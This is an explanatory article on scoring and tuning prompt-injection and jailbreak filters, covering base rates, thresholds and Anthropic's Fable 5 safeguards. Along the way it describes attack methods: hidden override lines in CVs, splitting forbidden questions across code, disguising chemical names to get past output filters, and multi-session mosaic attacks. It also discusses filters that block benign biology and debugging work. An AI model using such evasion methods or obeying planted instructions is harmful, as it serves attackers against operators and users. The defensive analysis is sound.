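# Designing prompt-injection and jailbreak filter pipelines for different attack rates and adversary skill

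## What the filters are for and how they are scored

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). These models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, agents that browse websites, read email and act on a person's behalf. The companies that operate the models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon. But people keep finding ways around that training, and agents read a lot of text written by strangers, so the companies also put filters around the model. A filter is any detector that scores an input, an output or a whole exchange for signs of attack.

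Filters make two kinds of error, blocking people who meant no harm and letting attacks through. With a given filter, an operator can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The right balance depends on how often attacks arrive and how skilled the attackers are.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, a user attacks the operator's rules with an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the usual techniques as asking the model to play an amoral character, writing the request in a code such as base64, and splitting a sensitive word into harmless-looking pieces.

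In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file. When a model reads them, they divert it from what its user or operator asked. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses software that has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of tokens, with nothing built in to separate instructions from data. OpenAI likens the attack to phishing, aimed at the AI instead of the person. NIST points out that the victim is often the model's own user.

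Writers don't always separate the two terms this way. Willison (2024) complained that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and some still do. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, and their prompts included typed commands to disregard earlier rules. NIST's category of "direct" prompt injection covers users who type instructions that conflict with an application's own. From here on, "prompt injection" means only instructions planted by a third party.

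A correct injection filter and a correct jailbreak filter treat some prompts differently. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a detector for injections alone. They reasoned that someone chatting directly with a model is unlikely to attack themselves, so an injection filter should pass nearly all plain chat. They also count a query as benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's rules. A typed request for a nerve agent recipe therefore counts as benign when scoring an injection filter but as an attack when scoring a jailbreak filter, so pooling the two filters' results would distort both.

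### One request through a pipeline

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a working Anthropic pipeline meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier design had an input filter, which read the prompt, and an output filter, which read the answer without the prompt. Testers beat the input filter by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and having the model reassemble it. They beat the output filter by having the model replace chemical names with innocent terms, such as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

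The newer design scores the exchange, meaning the answer together with what prompted it. As the guarded model writes, a small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. If the probe's score stays below a set level, the answer goes out. If the score passes that level, a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify such exchanges, scores the exchange too, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the answer goes out. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

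An agent's filter pipeline has to check more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Operators choose how to respond to a flag separately from how the filter scores requests. They can block the request, as Anthropic does when someone tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. They can also fall back to a less capable model. For example, a flagged biology question to Fable goes to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Users who switch off this fallback get a pause instead, and can edit the message and try again.

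The system can also ask the user for approval. Digital Watch's *Inside OpenAI’s battle to protect AI from prompt injection attacks* describes approval prompts before sensitive agent actions and a "Watch Mode" for financial or confidential sites. Asking the user suits injections, where the user is the likely victim and knows what they asked for, but it is useless against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

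Slower actions apply to the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained people review flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. Reviewers may dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or close the account and the person's other accounts, and people can appeal. How much harm a mistaken flag does depends largely on the action that follows. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 and getting the weaker model, which is irritating but much less serious than a ban for the same question.

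### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most filters produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and act when it exceeds a threshold. Jacob and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 22.8% of the injections in their test set and 2.9% of the harmless items. The table applies those rates, rounded to 23% and 3%, to an invented batch of 10,000 items, 1,000 of them attacks.

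| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |
| All items | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four numbers come out of such a table:

- The attack rate, or base rate, is the share of all items that are attacks: 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%.
- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags: 230 of 1,000, or 23%. Other names for it are true positive rate and recall.
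- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 270 of 9,000, or 3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks: 230 of 500, or 46%.

More than half of the alarms in this example are false, even though the false positive rate is only 3%. People often confuse that rate with precision and assume that 97% of alarms are correct. Precision depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the filter, and it falls as attacks get rarer.

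Raising the threshold on the same detector reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Jacob and colleagues found that at a threshold of 0.99988, PromptGuard's false positive rate fell to 1.03% and its detection rate to 12.8%. In the invented batch, false alarms drop from 270 to about 93, and the attacks caught drop from 230 to 128.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. At one end, the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and both rates are zero. At the other end, it flags everything, and both are 100%. A filter that scored at random would trace the straight diagonal between those ends. A useful filter's curve rises above the diagonal because it catches many attacks before it starts to flag much harmless traffic. Operators can choose a point on the curve by changing the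 threshold, but they need a better filter to get a better curve.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks (20.4% against 12.8%) when each filter's threshold was set to flag about 1% of harmless items.

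A filter's measured rates also depend on the test data, so a detection rate should always be given with the attacks it was measured on. Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on Meta's own test data, more than five times what Jacob and colleagues found on theirs. Their own detector caught 94.8% at the same false positive rate, but on a benchmark they had built and with thresholds they set on the test data. They say in the paper that they should have used separate data to set the thresholds.

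### What counts as an attack

All of these rates assume that somebody has already sorted the items into attacks and harmless ones. That sorting is harder than it looks.

A filter that looks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will flag a security tutorial that quotes it. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages and server responses for 3,963 telltale phrases. They got 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 after review. The rest included tutorials, documentation, code samples and news stories. Their final test was whether the text functions as an instruction to an automated system or merely describes or quotes one. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, similarly argues that labels should follow the attacker's intent, such as which tool the attacker is trying to trigger and to what effect, because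 endless wordings can produce the same action. The dataset in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) includes harmless instructions that use "ignore", "disregard" and "override", so that a detector cannot score well by spotting those verbs.

I would not lean on the tutorial case too hard, though

A model has no built-in way to distinguish a quotation from an instruction, so a susceptible one might follow the quoted text and cause harm the author didn't intend.

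Sometimes even a careful human reader cannot determine the right label from the text alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one version the clause claims an authority, such as a company policy that has "pre-authorized" the email assistant to send acknowledgments. In the other it says only that an automated reply would be fine. Sending a reply oversteps if the user asked the assistant only to summarize the inbox, but is appropriate if the user asked it to confirm receipt of contracts. Two versions of Meta's detector, given only the emails, distinguished the variants about as well as chance (AUC 0.43 and 0.59). The test is harsh because neither variant contains the override phrases those detectors learned to find, and a claim of authority may be true. But it does show that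 the label depends partly on what the user delegated, which the email alone does not reveal. A reputable sender does not settle the label either, because marking a source as trusted does not authorize every instruction it carries (*The Devil is in the Context*, 2026).

A site owner's hidden note asking AI crawlers to leave is also hard to classify. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of these notes, many in parts of a page that browsers never display. They labeled 4,093 of their confirmed instances as data protection and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, with some counted under both. They class these aims as defensive but still count the notes as injections. That is correct by function whenever a note tells a model to drop its task, because it diverts the model from what the user asked. The owner's intent, however, is to protect their own content. An operator might reasonably ignore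 the instruction, respect the owner's wish to keep crawlers out, and raise no alarm. Recording function and aim as separate labels helps because a single "attack" column would group this owner with someone trying to steal.

Jailbreaks are hard to label mostly because the user's intent is hard to judge. Suppose a novelist asks how a certain poison would kill a character. This is not an attack if the operator's rules allow a general answer, however grim the subject, but it is one if the novel is a pretext for getting a recipe. The opening message may be the same word for word in both cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. OpenAI, explaining how it trained GPT-5, says yes-or-no refusals based on the user's intent are poorly suited to requests that can be safe to answer in outline but dangerous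 to answer in detail. It trained the model to keep its output safe instead. Labellers can also judge the answer, because they can check whether it contains a workable recipe but cannot check the user's motives. This approach fails only when a filter blocked the request before the model answered.

Anthropic labels by subject matter. Its biology filter is meant to flag virology, toxicology and molecular design, whoever asks, and the company defines a false positive as a flag on content outside that scope. Under this definition, a vaccine researcher who is flagged and gets the weaker model counts as a correct detection, but the same researcher would count as a false positive if the labels were based on intent. The same filter can therefore have very different false positive rates on the same day's traffic, depending on how the traffic is labeled.

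A filter's detection rate depends on the unit being counted. If someone sends twenty rewordings of one forbidden request and the filter stops nineteen, the detection rate is 95% per message but zero per person, because the attacker has the answer. The web data has the same problem. In the collection of Khodayari and colleagues, one template accounts for 1,463 injections on two hosts, while another accounts for 1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts. The first is more common when counted by page but far less common when counted by host. An evaluation therefore has to fix the unit (message, page, session or account) before calculating any rate, and use the same unit for the attack rate and both error rates. Some attacks exist only at the larger unit. *The Devil is in the Context* describes a Mosaic Prompt attack, in which a user collects components through separate interactions and combines them elsewhere.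 Each message may be correctly labeled harmless even though the account belongs to an attacker.

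## How the attack rate decides what an alarm is worth

In the invented batch of 10,000 items above, one item in ten was an attack and 46% of PromptGuard's alarms were correct. Suppose instead that one item in a hundred is an attack and the filter stays the same. PromptGuard would catch 23 of the 100 attacks and flag 297 of the 9,900 harmless items, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

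Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision at any attack rate. Call the attack rate r, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Out of N items, N × r are attacks, and the filter flags N × r × d of them. The other N × (1 − r) items are harmless, and the filter flags N × (1 − r) × f of those. Dividing the flagged attacks by all the flagged items gives the precision, and N cancels:

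precision = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The rule is easier to use as a ratio of real alarms to false ones:

real alarms / false alarms = [r / (1 − r)] × [d / f]

The first factor depends only on the traffic and the second only on the filter. For PromptGuard at its default threshold, d / f is 23 / 3, or about 7.7. If there is one attack for every 9 harmless items, the filter therefore raises about 7.7 real alarms for every 9 false ones. If there is one attack for every 99 harmless items, it raises about 7.7 real alarms for every 99 false ones.

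When attacks are rare, halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision. Improving detection helps less once a filter is decent, because going from catching 65% of attacks to catching all of them would raise the number of real alarms by only about half.

### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Computer security researchers met this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that watches computers for break-ins. He began with the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they forget how rare the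 disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen machines that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an attack. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them, the share of real alarms would still be 58%. If it caught them all but its false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. He concluded that such a detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognizes attacks.

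Axelsson's site had one security officer, who also had other duties. He expected the officer to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false, even with enough time to investigate them all. His evidence came from studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, and he acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. His traffic figures were also assumptions. He found that several published detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times his standard of 1 in 100,000, although the best came close. He concluded that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving they could.

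### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues built PromptShield around the same concern. They distinguish a developer who filters one application's requests from a model provider who filters everything sent to the model. Injections are a smaller share of the provider's traffic than of an email assistant's, for example, because the provider also receives a huge volume of plain chat.

Their benchmark mixes harmless chat with harmless application requests, which pair an instruction with some text to work on. To make injections, they added a new task to that text in four ways:

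- They appended the task with no disguise.
- They put a command to ignore the earlier instructions in front of it.
- They put a fake answer to the original task in front of it, as if that task were finished.
- They combined these tricks.

They also included attacks from a public hacking contest and an existing attack toolkit. They trained on the simpler datasets and tested on different, harder ones. The phrases introducing the injected task also differed between training and testing, so a detector could not do well just by memorizing them.

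The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks, and tested it on roughly 24,000 more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of injections, while the best earlier detector, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. Much of the gain came from the training data, since a model far smaller than Llama, and slightly smaller than PromptGuard, caught 31.5% after training on the same examples.

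Training the detector on chat examples was particularly important. Jacob and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless application requests, then applied it to chat. The detector flagged 0.18% of chat messages if its training had included chat, and 0.38% if it had not. For a provider with mostly chat traffic, leaving chat out of the training data would roughly double the number of false alarms.

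The 65.3% figure is probably optimistic because the team set thresholds on the test data and left out attacks optimized by computer search, which they considered too expensive to be in scope. The false positive rate is also a rough estimate, since it is based on at most 24 false alarms (0.1% of 24,000 items).

Newer detectors are hard to compare with PromptShield, which caught 65.3% of injections at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because most evaluations of them go no lower than 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's activations, treats 1% as the strict setting for deployment. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen injection detectors at 1%, mostly on text that tools return to agents. A 2026 detector from Horizon-Labs did best overall on two agent benchmarks, catching 82% of injections on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but it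 caught 38% on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code. The closest result to PromptShield's setting is in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), where Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.4% of harmless prompts. Even that result isn't directly comparable, because it covers jailbreaks instead of injections and its false positive rate is four times as high.

Some of the false positive rates Liu measured are below 0.1%, but the true rates may be higher. At its default threshold, the Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs. A filter with a true false positive rate of 0.5% would have about an 18% chance of doing the same, if the outputs were independent. The same detector flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs.

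### One filter at three attack rates

The table applies PromptShield's 65.3% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate to a million items at three attack rates. The lowest attack rate, 8 in a million, is roughly the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed an injection.

| Attack rate | Attacks | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 6,533 | 3,467 | 990 | 87% |
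| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 653 | 347 | 999 | 40% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

As attacks become rarer, the real alarms almost disappear, but the number of false alarms barely changes from row to row because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every case. Real and false alarms are equally common when about 1 item in 650 is an attack. To reach the same balance at 8 attacks per million items, this filter would need a false positive rate of about 5 in a million, roughly 190 times lower than the one Jacob and colleagues measured.

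If 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, 9% of alarms would be real attacks at PromptShield's looser threshold, which has 94.8% detection and a 1% false positive rate. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 40% but let about seven times as many attacks through.

The calculation also assumes that the filter performs in service as it did in the test, which it may not. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that, at a 5% false positive rate, one of its trained detectors caught 94% of attacks on familiar data but 52% on unfamiliar data. An operator would need to measure the table's rates on their own traffic before relying on the precision column.

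### Benchmarks that are half attacks

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a documentation page for its Guardrails toolkit, reports results on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, 500 of them attacks. With the default model, the filter's precision is 1.000 at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, which means it raised no false alarms on the 500 harmless conversations.

A filter with this result could still have poor precision in deployment. One that flags 0.6% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 500. If it detected 95% of attacks, its precision would be 99.4% on traffic that is half attacks, but 14% if 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, which means six out of seven alarms would be false. The test also can't confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a single false alarm among 500 harmless conversations is already 0.2%.

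Such mixes are common. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, reviewed public injection datasets and listed several in which 37% to 50% of the items were attacks. A balanced set is practical because it needs far fewer items to measure the detection rate. If only 1 item in 1,000 were an attack, a test set would need 500,000 items to include 500 attacks. With enough harmless items, a balanced set can also measure the false positive rate. Its precision figure is not worth keeping, since an operator can calculate a better one from those two rates and an estimate of the real attack rate.

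In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated how the precision of a detector they had trained changes with the attack rate. On the test set's own mix of items, the detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a common average of precision and detection rate. Its precision was 89% when 1 item in 10 was an attack, 43% at 1 in 100 and 7% at 1 in 1,000.

A capable general model can have the same problem. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored an F1 of about 91 out of 100 as a detector but flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. If 1 page in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1% of the model's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every attack.

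### Are filters useless when attacks are rare?

Figures like these suggest a simple argument. Attacks are rare, so most alarms are false, so filters are useless.

The premise is reasonable for a provider's chat traffic and for the open web. It need not hold everywhere.

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false only if the filter flags more harmless items than attacks. Most filters do, but a narrow enough one might not. The keyword search by Khodayari and colleagues matched 20,350 pages out of 1.2 billion in the Common Crawl web archive, and they confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. That is a precision of 48% at an attack rate of about 8 in a million. Precision was this high because the search wrongly matched only about 9 harmless pages in a million. Nobody knows how many injections it missed, since it could find only those that used a listed phrase.

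A filter can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. The chance of catching an attack is the detection rate, which stays at 65.3% in every row of the table above, while the chance that a given alarm is real falls to 0.5%. An O'Reilly post that retells Axelsson's argument gets this wrong when it likens the chance of catching an attacker to the chance of being struck by lightning.

Even those alarms are informative. At 8 attacks per million items, a reviewer would have to read about 125,000 items chosen at random to find one attack, but only about 190 items flagged by the filter.

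Whether 190 false alarms per attack is too many depends on what each alarm triggers. If an alarm only sends the item to a second model, finding one attack takes about 190 extra model calls. If it closes an account, the operator punishes about 190 innocent people for every attacker. In Anthropic's month-long trial, fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe sent to the guard model ended in a flag. That rate is acceptable when an alarm only triggers another automatic check, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm led to a ban. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe the same use of probes in agents and note that each false alarm still adds delay, because the second check is slower.

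False alarms do much more harm when they stop an agent's work. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any harmless tool output during it. ProtectAI v2, an older detector, flagged 30% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and would have blocked 69% of tasks. Even a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% per output would have about a 2% chance of falsely blocking a task in which the agent reads 20 outputs.

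*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) makes a more careful version of the argument from rarity. It says that detectors need an extremely low false positive rate to be effective and that many existing ones fall short, which is partly why it proposes a different kind of defense. This is a fair objection to a filter that blocks automatically, as Axelsson's is to one that sends every alarm to a single tired person. Neither objection rules out a milder response to the same alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about break-ins. Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so the paper studies policies of waiting before responding.

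### When attacks surge for a day

Attacks could become a hundred times as common for a day if somebody published an injection template that works. The next table shows this case, again for a million items, with PromptShield's rates unchanged.

| Attack rate | Alarms | Missed attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 1,000,000 (ordinary day) | 1,005 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 800 in 1,000,000 (surge) | 1,522 | 277 | 34% |
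| 1 in 1,000 (ordinary day) | 1,652 | 347 | 40% |
| 1 in 10 (surge) | 66,230 | 34,670 | 99% |

In the first pair of rows, a hundredfold increase in attacks raises the number of alarms by only half, because almost all of the original alarms were false. A team watching only the alarm count might dismiss the increase, even though each alarm is now about 66 times as likely to be real. In the second pair, the number of alarms rises fortyfold and nearly all of them are real, so the difficulty is handling them in time. In Shire and Kim's figures, precision also rises with the attack rate, from 7% when 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack to 89% when 1 in 10 is.

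A response that suits an ordinary day can therefore be wrong during a surge. Staff who have learned that 199 alarms in 200 are false may dismiss them on a day when a third are real. Axelsson mentions old burglars' advice to tackle an alarm system during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

The table holds the filter's error rates fixed, but a real surge in attacks can change them too. If every attacker copies the same template, the filter may catch nearly all of the attacks or nearly none, so its average detection rate is a poor guide to how it will perform that day.

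A surge in harmless traffic can also raise the alarm count. Shire and Kim's detector flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts they drew from public collections. If a news story about jailbreaks made such prompts 1% of all traffic, they would produce about 3 false alarms per 1,000 items, three times PromptShield's entire false positive rate. Operators can't distinguish this from a surge in attacks by the alarm count alone, but they can by checking a small sample of the flagged items. A sample of 30 would include about ten attacks at 34% precision and probably none at 0.5%.

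## Choosing a threshold from the costs of both errors

Whether 199 false alarms out of 200 is too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack. Those two harms and the attack rate determine the best threshold.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Suppose a filter scores an item, and let p be the probability that an item with that score is an attack. Flagging does harm only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Letting the item through does harm only if it is an attack, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

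p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a miss

Bayes' rule splits the left side into r / (1 − r), the odds of an attack given only the attack rate r, and the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among attacks divided by how common it is among harmless items. If 2% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless items get a certain score, its likelihood ratio is 20. Moving the odds to the right side gives the rule:

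flag when likelihood ratio > [(1 − r) / r] × [cost of a false positive / cost of a miss]

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. If 1 item in 10,000 is an attack, the cut-off is about 1, and the operator should flag anything that looks slightly more like an attack than ordinary traffic. If 1 item in a million is an attack, the cut-off is about 100. If 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, the cut-off is about 0.1, so the filter should pass only items that look at least ten times more like harmless traffic than attacks.

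Moving from PromptShield's strict threshold (65.3% detection, 0.1% false positives) to its looser one (94.8% detection, 1% false positives) adds 29.5 percentage points of detection and 0.9 points of false positives, a ratio of about 33. The looser threshold is therefore better whenever the cut-off is below this ratio. The table gives the total cost per million items, counting each false positive as 1 and each miss as 10,000.

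| Attack rate | No filter | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 348,000 | 62,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 10,500 |

At the lower attack rate, the loose threshold is slightly worse than having no filter at all, even though it catches nearly every attack.

In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors* (2001), Gaffney and Ulvila calculated the expected cost of operating at each point on the ROC curve of a detector for computer break-ins. They showed that the best point depends on the curve, the cost ratio, and the probability of an intrusion. They also modeled the operator's decision whether to respond after each report. In their analysis, a detector has value only if its reports can change what the operator does.

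### Fixing a false positive budget instead

Many operators choose a threshold without weighing the costs of errors. They decide what share of harmless items they are willing to flag, then catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that the best way to do this is to flag the items with the highest likelihood ratios. The cost-based approach ranks items in the same order, so the two differ only in where they set the threshold.

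A false-alarm budget makes sense when something limits how many false alarms the operator can handle, such as a review team that can read 200 cases a day. It also suits a new product with no history of attacks, because the operator can set the threshold using harmless traffic alone.

The cost rule is better than a fixed budget when the operator can at least roughly estimate the attack rate and the cost ratio, particularly if the attack rate varies, because a fixed budget stays the same when the rate changes. In the table above, a 0.1% budget is the right choice at 1 attack in a million but costs more than five times as much as the looser threshold at 1 in 10,000.

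Every false-alarm budget implies a judgment about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, choosing PromptShield's strict threshold over the loose one avoids flagging about 9,000 harmless items per million but misses 295 more attacks. That is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. This could be reasonable for a filter that closes accounts, but it would be hard to justify for one meant to block help with a biological weapon.

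When a missed attack could be catastrophic, an operator might set a minimum detection rate instead of a false-positive budget and accept whatever false positives result. But the operator can measure detection only on attacks it already has.

### Fallback as a cheaper error

The costs in the rule depend on which action the operator takes. The cost of a false positive is what a harmless user loses from that action, and the cost of a miss is the harm the action would have prevented. If harmless users lose a tenth as much from a fallback to a weaker model as from a refusal, and the fallback prevents the same harm, the cut-off also drops to a tenth, so the operator can flag more.

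When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. In its launch post, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal." The classifiers that flag requests cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

Outside tests support that, at least for exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports the testing company Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

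Fallback may hurt results more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. Developers using Fable through Anthropic's API get a plain refusal unless they switch fallback on, so a mistaken flag can do them more harm than it does someone using the app.

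Fallback prevents less harm than refusal if the weaker model can still help the attacker. Anthropic says that Opus 5, which has since taken over the biology fallbacks, can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can. It applies similar reasoning to the Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without this fallback, but the more capable Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use requests, which could serve either research or an attack. A miss does more harm when the model is more capable, which justifies a lower cut-off.

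Billing for refused requests also raises the cost of false positives, because harmless users pay when the filter is wrong. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some Fable requests that it refuses before producing any output. It sensibly limits these charges to biology, distillation and AI development, the categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

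### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to flag requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch. A request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. An operator following the rule would also flag requests that are probably harmless when the cut-off is below 1.

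The cybersecurity classifiers divide requests into four groups. Anthropic intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do. It expects to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. It doesn't intend to block benign uses, such as debugging and log analysis, but some of those requests also fall inside the margin.

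Anthropic gives two reasons for the margin. A wider margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can achieve, because a trick that makes a request look slightly safer may only give the attacker access to the low-risk requests inside the margin.

According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is not comparable to the 0.05% of exchanges that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports, because that figure comes from the trial of a narrower weapons filter and a session can contain many exchanges. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic was for a separate Fable safeguard against AI development work.

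Suppose the true fallback rate was 5% and 1 session in 1,000 was an attack. Out of a million sessions, 50,000 would involve a fallback, and at most 1,000 of those, or 2%, could be attacks. That would still be worthwhile if catching one attack mattered more than avoiding about 50 unnecessary fallbacks, which is plausible for the harms Anthropic has in mind. But this is an average over all the flags. The likelihood-ratio rule concerns the marginal flags, deep in the safety margin, which would catch far fewer attacks per fallback.

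The average also hides how unevenly the filters affect users. A biologist would have run into them constantly, though most users would rarely have noticed them. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, while Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks.

The blogger thezvi defends the margin in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time, because Anthropic would not have released Fable without strong safeguards. This is a good argument for releasing Fable with a crude filter, but it doesn't show that the filter had to stay crude. The same post says Anthropic should work to reduce the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%.

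Anthropic then widened the margin under government pressure. On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The method got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. In its own tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

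If Anthropic's tests are right, the missed requests did almost no direct harm, and the cost rule would not justify accepting more false positives to stop them. But the episode left all of the model's users without it for more than two weeks. An operator can reasonably count that loss as a cost of a miss, though it results more from how others react to jailbreaks than from the jailbreaks themselves.

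### Hidden safeguards and the June reversal

Fable launched with one safeguard that weakened its answers without telling the user. It applied when the system detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The original system card, as thezvi quotes it, listed methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of organizations would account for most of the affected traffic.

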